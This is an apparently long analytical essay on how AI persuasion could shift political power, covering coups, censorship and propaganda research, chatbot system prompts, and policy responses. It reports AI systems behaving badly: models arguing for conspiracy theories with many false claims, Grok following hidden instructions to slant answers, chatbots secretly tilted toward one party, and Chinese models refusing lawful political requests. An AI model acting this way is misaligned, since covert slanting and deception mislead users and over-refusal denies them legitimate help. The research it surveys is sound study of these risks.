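In December 2025, an AI-generated video from an invented French television channel reported that a colonel had overthrown President Emmanuel Macron. It had more than 16 million views before its creator removed it, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*. Facebook had refused to block it. An African head of state was worried enough to contact Macron, which Heise's *Fake news about coup* reports he did by direct message. The video fooled the African leader, but he learned the truth by sending one message. French officers had even less reason to act on the video, because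 they could see for themselves that there was no coup.

Forgers have also tried to weaken armies at war. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels circulated fake videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender. The videos had about 130,000 views in two weeks (gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026)). That is a small audience, and a fake video would have to spread much faster to affect a coup.

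Three days after that report, soldiers in Niger attacked sites around the capital, including the presidential palace. AP (2026) describes them as mostly young men angry about worsening militant violence, and reports that Russian forces helped the government defeat them. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television went off the air for just over an hour, then returned with a statement from the defence minister. According to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), the rebels broadcast no political demands. Singh would expect a revolt by junior soldiers who never claimed victory to fail, but Russian air and ground support explains the failure equally well. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautions that the public evidence does not yet show an organised plan to take power.

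The closest link between synthetic media and a coup attempt involves a video that was probably genuine. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view. He looked so strange in his televised New Year's address that some opponents called it a deepfake, though later analysis found no proof. A week later, a lieutenant and a few soldiers seized the state radio station and said the address had increased their doubts about his fitness to govern. They called on the public to rise up rather than announcing that the army had already joined them, and loyal forces defeated them within hours.

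## Holding power by controlling what people hear

A ruler already in power has years to persuade people and can stop most of them from ever hearing a contradiction, whereas coup plotters have a few hours to convince officers, and the government is usually still free to contradict them. In the simple model of two rival persuaders, a ruler who reaches 80% of the public with broadcasters only as persuasive as elite debaters has about ten times the influence of a challenger who reaches 5% with the AI that beat those debaters.

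The ruler can also repeat a message before its effect fades, and usually asks less of people than the leaders of an uprising, who need them to do something dangerous. A ruler mostly needs people to keep going to work and stay away from protests.

### One radio network, two governments

Germany in the early 1930s provides an unusually good test of how radio affects political support, because control of the radio changed while the listeners stayed the same. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic Weimar government was broadcasting political news in its own favour, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with better access. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis used the radio to campaign, and it increased their support in the last competitive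 election five weeks later.

The effect changed direction in five weeks, which would be unexpected if radio owners had simply been less sympathetic to the Nazis. But the Nazis still got only 43.9% of the vote, even with the radio, the police and their own stormtroopers. Adena and colleagues also found that listeners' existing views mattered. Later antisemitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a long history of antisemitism, and fewer where it had been weak.

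### Access that people do not use

A ruler may not need to close every rival channel. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to tools to bypass the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. Nearly half of the students given access never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

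Some students also received four months of encouragement to visit Western news sites. After the encouragement ended, they still spent 435% more time on foreign news sites on average, and about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment finished. This suggests that they had stayed away because they underestimated how useful the sites would be, rather than out of fear.

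The news also made these students more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more willing to act for change. On a ranking that combined all the measures, the median student rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The shift was moderate but it lasted, whereas most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI fades.

Censored news spread only slowly to other people. When a student who regularly read foreign news learned of a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students got free access to foreign news. But if every student were also encouraged to read it, they calculate that enough would do so for the news to reach all students.

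### Changing the subject

Governments can also fill the channels that people do use. Journalists and academics had long believed that the Chinese government paid people to argue with its critics online while posing as ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts, almost all by government employees reporting that they had done their assigned work.

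About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to martyrs. Another 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. The pattern was similar in other counties, and the government fabricates an estimated 448 million posts a year.

The posts came in bursts, often at times when protest was more likely. After riots in Shanshan, in far western China, the Zhanggong office sent an email about them at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that could lead to collective action. The timing supports that inference, but it does not show that the posts distracted anybody.

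The government had a huge supply of writers but hardly used them to argue, which is some evidence against the idea that rulers lack only better arguments. Officials may have avoided debates they expected to lose, in which case an AI that out-argues champion debaters could persuade them to argue more. But replying to a complaint also draws attention to it, so a government that wants people to think about something else may value AI more for producing millions of cheerful posts than for winning arguments.

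### Rulers whom people believe

Distraction is one part of a wider change in how dictators rule. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many modern dictators survive by convincing the public that they are competent, whereas earlier ones relied on terror. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, the share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62% for those who took office in the 1980s to 28% for those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for those who took office in the 1970s to 16% for the 2000s group.

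In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) model a country where a small informed elite can see whether the ruler is competent, but the public has to guess. People judge from their own living standards, state propaganda, and whatever the elite can say through independent media. If they conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they revolt. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the elite's silence, but this leaves less for living standards.

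The theory predicts that educated people will be harder to fool, and results from the Gallup World Poll, a large international survey, are consistent with that. In the countries with the least press freedom, people without a degree were almost 8 percentage points more likely than graduates to say that their media were free. Graduates also approved of their leaders less than non-graduates did in authoritarian states, but more in established democracies.

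However, in some countries people find it frightening when a stranger asks about the president. People with less education might know just as much but be more careful about what they say. Guriev and Treisman accept that polling in unfree societies is difficult, but note that most experts think Vladimir Putin in Russia and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela had real public support for long periods.

### Rulers whom nobody believes

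A regime can also last when most people privately want it gone. The economist Timur Kuran calls the reason preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. In the model that Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, sets out, a person choosing a public position weighs two things:

value of a public position = reward from others + comfort of being honest

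The reward for supporting a side grows with the number of people already on it. Each person ignores how their choice affects the country, since one more supporter will hardly change who governs. Someone who hates the regime will therefore praise it while the opposition looks small, and switch sides when the opposition looks large enough.

Suppose ten people in a ministry all want the president gone. The first and second will each say so once one other person has. The third is waiting for two others to speak, the fourth for three, and so on up to the tenth, who is waiting for nine. Nobody speaks, so all ten appear loyal. Then the first has a bad day and speaks anyway. The second joins in, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the third had been waiting for three others instead of two, the protest would have stopped at two people, and an outsider could not have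 seen the difference the day before.

Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even people with good reason to expect them. In September 1977, a CIA study called Iran an island of stability, and the Shah fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. The theory is hard to test before a regime falls, because hidden opposition looks the same as no opposition.

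If Kuran is right, a ruler can survive as long as each person expects the others to stay quiet, even if nobody has been persuaded that the government is good. Keeping others from hearing the first two people who speak out may help the ruler more than a brilliant speech would. Fabricated posts from supposedly contented citizens could help too.

AI could give such a ruler a source of information that the Shah lacked. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and a government that could read those conversations might learn who was close to speaking out. But once people suspected this, they would presumably start lying to their chatbots too.

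### How an assistant gets its politics

When people get most of their news through an AI assistant, whoever controls it has much of the power over them that governments once got from radio. The first influence on the assistant's answers is the text it learned from. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, reports that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among them, although both come from American companies.

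A government can have this influence without contacting the developer, by publishing a great deal and censoring everyone else. This is probably easiest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

Developers then use post-training to teach a model how to answer, including what to refuse. After that, they can change its behaviour with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users usually don't see. A separate filter may block some questions or answers.

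Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into X, showed in 2025 how quickly a system prompt can change what people hear. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed one employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without permission, and began publishing its prompts. In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted that instruction and later blamed older instructions that an update had brought back.

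People noticed all of these changes because the results were strange. An instruction to leave out the best argument for free buses would be much harder to spot. Publishing prompts helps people find such instructions, but it does not reveal what a company did in training.

### What Chinese models refuse

The clearest measurements of political control over AI assistants come from China, where AI services must register with the internet regulator before they launch. By November 2025, 611 had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%, according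 to CEIAS. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. These differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, which Pan and Xu take as evidence that technology and markets cannot fully explain them.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names, so that the same request concerned Beijing, Washington or an invented city. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request was about China.

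The AI models were also more likely to refuse requests for help with organising people than requests for help with expressing an opinion, even when the person wanted to organise support for the government. Whether a request was for or against the government mattered less. Kuran's model would predict this of a nervous regime, since any crowd can show people how many others are willing to turn out. The AI models also refused some criticism that made no attempt to organise people, so they were less selective than human censors, who often let criticism through.

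Comparing the two countries' models directly gave a much less certain result. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18 points more on political requests than on other harmful requests of similar severity, but with only eight models this could easily be chance. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated the difference. The study also cannot show that Chinese regulations caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models differ in many other ways.

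### Power for the suppliers

Elsewhere, the companies themselves make most of these choices. This is why Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if every campaign has equal access to the technology.

Suppose two parties use the same company's chatbot, and each has 2 million conversations with voters. The chatbot wins 5 votes per 100 conversations for one party and 4 for the other. The favoured party gains 20,000 more votes, nearly enough to have changed the 2020 presidential result in Wisconsin. To detect this 1-point difference reliably, the other party would need an experiment with about 80,000 people, half talking to this chatbot and half to a rival company's. Few parties could afford that. It would be cheaper to count the factual claims the chatbot makes for each side, since chatbots that make more claims tend to be more persuasive.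 But this would miss a chatbot that made equally many claims for both sides and gave one side weaker ones.

A company that tilted its chatbot this way would have influence over an election, but no control over soldiers or courts. It would also risk losing its customers if somebody leaked the instructions. The tilt is more dangerous when the government asks for it, because a government can threaten a company's licence, contracts or executives, and can make leaking the instructions a crime.

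### What a government could not control

Competition is the most obvious limit on this kind of control, because somebody whose assistant refuses to discuss a protest can ask another one. But people are less likely to notice that something is missing if the assistant answers and leaves the protest out. Chen and Yang's findings on students also suggest that most people would not look for a better assistant, even if it were free. Switching helps less if the alternatives were trained on the same censored text, and *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested. A determined government can remove most competition by licensing domestic assistants and blocking foreign ones.

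Open models are harder to remove, because the government cannot recall the copies, read the conversations or add a system prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions trained into a model remain in every copy, and they found the extra caution about China in open models too. But owners can undo these restrictions with further training. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

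A government could still ban such models, block the downloads and punish people who have them. It would not need to catch everyone, because an offline model has no information about events after its training. If the model searches the web for news, it will find only what the government has left online.

People's everyday experience limits what a ruler can make them believe, and it is the limit that rulers can do least about. No broadcaster can persuade people that bread is cheap when they are paying high prices for it. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that their president is competent, and believe that prices rise sharply in 20% of years under a competent president and 60% under an incompetent one. After three years in a row of sharp price rises, they should put the chance that the president is competent below 4%.

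But a persuader can offer an excuse. If people come to believe that foreign sanctions would push up prices in 70% of years under a competent president and 80% under an incompetent one, the same three years lower their estimate of the chance that the president is competent only to 40%. In Guriev and Treisman's theory, rulers use propaganda to blame outside conditions in this way. The excuse is presumably harder to believe if a neighbouring country under the same sanctions has stable prices.

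War losses are easier to hide than prices, because each family sees only its own. Suppose a country of 50 million people has lost 50,000 soldiers, and 150 people knew each of them. If the deaths are spread evenly and few people knew more than one of the dead, about 15% of the population knew one. Somebody who asked 20 friends would hear of about three deaths. If only 5,000 soldiers had died, the same person would probably hear of none. So people could work out roughly how bad the war was by talking to each other. A government that wants to hide its losses can make people too frightened to ask.

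The people whose support keeps a ruler in office are usually the hardest to deceive. Generals see the casualty reports, and ministers know whether sanctions are really to blame for the country's economic problems. A ruler who controlled every AI assistant in the country might prevent an uprising by people who lack this information, but would still have to pay, frighten or divide the insiders who could stage a coup.

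## Debunking, health advice and the case for restricting the capability

The same AI that could help a ruler mislead a country can also talk people out of false beliefs and give them sound medical advice, so restricting persuasive AI could do harm as well as good. How much harm depends on whether the good uses need the same abilities as the bad ones.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

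Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, roughly a fifth of its starting level. The researchers asked people in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded.

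In September 2026, Costello and colleagues corrected their data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. After the correction, the drop was still about 20% and was still present after two months, but the exact figures above come from the original version.

The persistence is surprising, because only about 14% of the AI's effect on opinions about British policy remained after five to ten months. Perhaps the next news story can easily reverse a change of opinion about free buses, whereas people who learn that their best evidence was fake can't easily go back to relying on it. That is only a guess, and the persistence was measured over a shorter period, two months.

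*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why debunking works by removing its possible ingredients one at a time. The standard conversation with the AI lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. No other change made a clear difference, including presenting the conversation as a debate, telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and halving the length of its replies. The comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so these changes may have weakened the effect by less than that. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's own reasons for their belief had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

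If debunking depends on evidence, it should be harder when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts.

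Almost nothing was known about the man who had shot at Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the AI relied less on rebuttal and more on asking questions and advising people to wait for reliable information. Two months later, people who had talked to it were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people believed about a later attack on a church.

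### Vaccines and election rumours

An unrelated chat is a weak comparison for a chatbot, because health agencies and election officials already have leaflets and websites. Sharath Guntuku, who led a trial of vaccine chatbots, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test."

That trial concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to receive nothing, to read their government's material on the vaccine, or to spend at least three minutes with one of two chatbots. The official material raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard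 deviations (a measure of how much answers vary). A chatbot with GPT-4o's usual style raised it by 0.48, and one that kept its replies short raised it by 0.33. After 45 days, the official material still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. Neither the official material nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who reported that their child had received the vaccine.

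*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* describes a larger trial of 7,368 Americans, recruited in October 2025. GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7. An official brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and neither difference between the AI and the brochure was statistically significant. The AI produced more increases of over 30 points than the brochure did. A second AI with web search rated only 0.4% of the chatbot's claims medically inaccurate, whereas AI fact-checking rated 19% of claims inaccurate in the *Science* experiments on political persuasion. A chatbot can evidently persuade people without making many errors when the subject has well-established facts, many of which were presumably in its training data.

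These trials may overstate how well leaflets work, because parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial could not move on for three minutes, while people may throw a real leaflet away unread. They also overstate how well chatbots would work, since most people ignore an invitation to talk to one.

A trial in China had a better result, this time on vaccination. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents of girls in 90 school classes access to a chatbot for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes got only the usual local promotion. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings. By the end of the trial, only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had received the vaccine.

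The Chinese chatbot made no detectable difference to how many parents were willing to vaccinate. It seems to have helped parents who were already willing to act on that willingness, much as most of the extra signatures from AI conversations about petitions came from existing supporters. But the trial compared the chatbot with the usual promotion, which is a weaker comparison than a leaflet that parents had to read, so it does not show that a chatbot was necessary.

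Rumours about elections bear more directly on political power. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested "prebunking", which means warning people about a falsehood before they encounter it. Shortly before the 2024 US election, they had GPT-4o warn registered voters about false rumours, such as claims that non-citizens were deciding elections, before the voters read articles spreading those rumours. Among 5,432 voters, the warnings lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 points in a follow-up after the election. They also made people less likely to believe rumours that the warnings had not discussed.

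Trust in the national count rose by 0.16 points at first, but the researchers could no longer detect this gain after the election, when Republicans' trust rose sharply because their candidate had won. A written article worked about as well as a chatbot against the rumours, although only 624 people were assigned to articles, too few to rule out a small difference. The field campaign in Houston before the same election had no detectable effect on the belief that non-citizens often vote, so these small gains might disappear outside a survey.

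People can also learn about politics from a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues ran experiments with 2,858 people in Britain. Talking to an AI made people's beliefs about political facts more accurate, by about as much as searching the internet did. The result held across several models and sets of instructions.

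Leaflets seem to work well when most people have the same few worries, which is probably true of parents considering a vaccine. An AI has more to add when people hold a view for different reasons, as believers in conspiracy theories often do. A ban on persuasive chatbots would therefore not harm vaccination campaigns much, but no leaflet could do what the chatbots did in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

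### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for it or one that argued against it. An AI fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The researchers allowed the models to lie except in the third experiment, in which they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

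The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
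| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, debunking had no consistent advantage over promoting the theory in its effect on average belief. With OpenAI's ordinary safeguards in place, GPT-4o still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. People rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, perhaps partly because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

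Debunking did better on other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who talked to a debunking AI changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who talked to a promoting one. When the promoting AI then admitted that it had misled people and corrected its false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

The researchers also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would publish it. After debunking, the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by at most 9 points for any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. A plotter who wants a rumour to spread would therefore gain less from these conversations than the changes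 in belief suggest, but this would not hinder a plotter who only needs one colonel to believe something privately.

### Requiring accuracy

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, and the researchers detected no loss in its ability to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o tried to use accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in most conversations even without the accuracy instruction, and people's belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build this kind of restraint into a powerful model.

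Few other restrictions would protect people as much as requiring accuracy while giving up so little good, but a persuader can still use true statements to create a false impression, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. When GPT-4o was told to be accurate and still argued for a conspiracy theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. Suppose a city makes its buses free, and the number of passengers doubles while crime on the buses rises by 40%. A chatbot can truthfully say that crime rose by 40% and leave out that the risk to each passenger fell by 30%, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will find nothing false.

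An accuracy rule would also do nothing about an honest persuader who is very effective. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less so. Whether AI persuasion makes voters better or worse informed depends on what it replaces, since much ordinary campaigning is also selective or misleading.

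An accuracy rule also requires somebody to decide what is accurate. That is easy for settled questions like the shape of the Earth, but hard in the week after a shooting, while facts are still emerging. Some conspiracy theories also turn out to be true. A government that hides its war losses could use the rule to stop every chatbot in the country from estimating them.

### Warnings and limits on speed

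A warning can help people resist AI persuasion even if it does not reveal what a particular chatbot is for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with an AI, some participants were told that developers and users can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. Warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

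This makes a warning harder to evade than a label that depends on the persuader's honesty. A plotter will not announce that a chatbot is manipulative, but a school, a phone company or an election authority could give the general warning to everyone. However, Orchinik and Rand tested the warning only immediately before a conversation.

A warning would be especially useful if it weakened political persuasion without weakening debunking. *Just the Facts* offers some hope of this. Debunking lowered belief by 9.1 points when people knew the AI would try to change their minds and by 10.9 points when they did not, a difference well within chance. But that experiment told people the AI's aim without suggesting it might be biased. Orchinik and Rand have not tested their stronger warning on debunking or health advice, and it could make people doubt those too, although it did not detectably reduce people's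 general trust in AI.

Limiting how much and how quickly an AI may write could remove its lead over coached debaters, as it did when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. A moderate limit might do little harm, since in *Just the Facts* the AI debunked conspiracy theories about as well with 588 words per conversation as with 1,226. However, the slowed AI wrote only about 350 words per conversation, and nobody knows how well debunking would work under a limit that strict. In the first HPV trial, the chatbot with short replies had the smallest effect.

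The limit would also be a nuisance in every conversation unrelated to politics. A regulator could apply it only to campaign chatbots, but a campaign could get around it by having volunteers paste in longer messages, or by talking to each voter more often. Even a chatbot that obeyed the limit could hold thousands of conversations at once and persuade as well as a coached champion in each.

### Withholding models and transcripts

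Researchers could withhold models they have trained to persuade, and transcripts that record how much each conversation changed someone's mind. This would slow down a small group that wanted to train a reward model like the one in the *Science* experiments but had no users of its own to collect such data from.

Withholding the conversations would not slow down a company with millions of users, which could quickly collect its own. It would also achieve little against anybody with access to a good commercial model, because the reward model barely improved those models. It would hinder researchers who want to check the results or build defences. Outsiders can rerun Costello and colleagues' corrected analysis, for example, because the data and code are published. Researchers could compromise by publishing the figures and showing the transcripts only to people who explain what they want them for.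 Universities already do this with sensitive medical records, though it favours well-connected researchers.

### Laws and company thresholds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

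The ban does not cover debunking or vaccine advice, because a chatbot that gives people accurate reasons does not impair their ability to decide. For the same reason, it does not cover an AI that wins an election by giving accurate reasons to enormous numbers of voters. The ban would be difficult to apply to a misleading political campaign. A prosecutor would have to show that the chatbot changed decisions and that significant harm was likely to follow, although the effect on any one voter might be a couple of points on a survey scale.

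The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even where it applies, the ban is a weak defence against a ruler who controls the prosecutors, and a fine will not deter plotters who are willing to commit treason. The ban is more useful against companies, which have money to lose and employees who might report them.

Developers' safety frameworks work earlier, by setting a level of ability at which a model needs extra protection. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. DeepMind's new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

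There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's decision. A persuasion score does not distinguish a model that talks people out of conspiracy theories from one that promotes them, and GPT-5.2's refusals show that which requests a model refuses can matter more than how capable it is. The usage rules that OpenAI relies on instead deal more directly with what a model will do. But OpenAI's revised framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a bloodless coup might not cause harm on that scale for years.

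Each company sets its own threshold and can change it, as OpenAI did. A European code of practice that both OpenAI and Google have signed partly addresses this by listing harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The code does not bind anybody who runs a copy of an open model. Tests before release can also miss what customers later achieve with better instructions or further training.

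### Open or restricted access

All of these measures raise the question of who would keep the ability to persuade. If everybody has it, fraudsters and foreign intelligence services will have it too. If governments or companies restrict it, the few who keep it will face opponents who can't respond as persuasively. Clark describes a choice between letting the market distribute persuasive AI, which could make advertising far more effective, and reserving it for governments, which could help authoritarian regimes stay in power.

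People who favour restriction can point to how readily most of the models promoted conspiracy theories. Before such models existed, misleading 10,000 people in personal conversations required a large staff. Supporters of open access can reply that the models help debunkers too, and that a correction more than undid the damage.

But the correction came immediately, from the same AI, to people who were still taking part in a study. Outside a study, somebody first has to find the people with false beliefs. If a debunker texted all 10,000 and got the 1% reply rate that campaign chatbots get, only 100 would hear the correction. The defence of open access is stronger when both sides are already talking to the same people, as rival parties do before an election.

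Supporters of open access object that restriction would let a government decide who gets an exemption. A ruling party that denied its rivals the technology would have AI's advantage over human persuaders among voters both sides reached, on top of any advantage it already had from controlling broadcasters.

A restricted system could try to prevent this by giving every registered party equal access. That would help in a country with an independent election authority. Elsewhere, the government decides which parties can register, and journalists, charities and protest movements might get nothing. Open access does not make rivals equal either, because a charity with the same chatbot as the ruling party still has to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the benefits may go mainly to corporations, campaigns and states that can already afford to do so.

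Restricting particular uses partly avoids this dilemma. A rule could require large chatbot providers to refuse to invent evidence and to tell users when somebody has paid for an answer to favour one side. It would apply mainly to companies that already have an audience, leaving small groups free to argue and barely hindering debunkers. Providers could still secretly use the capability themselves, so outsiders would need enough access to test whether a model argues equally well for different parties.

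Open models would protect a party from a provider that secretly favours one side, but anyone can retrain them to lie. A government that wants to prevent such retraining has to restrict copies of the models, and then the party has to trust a provider again.
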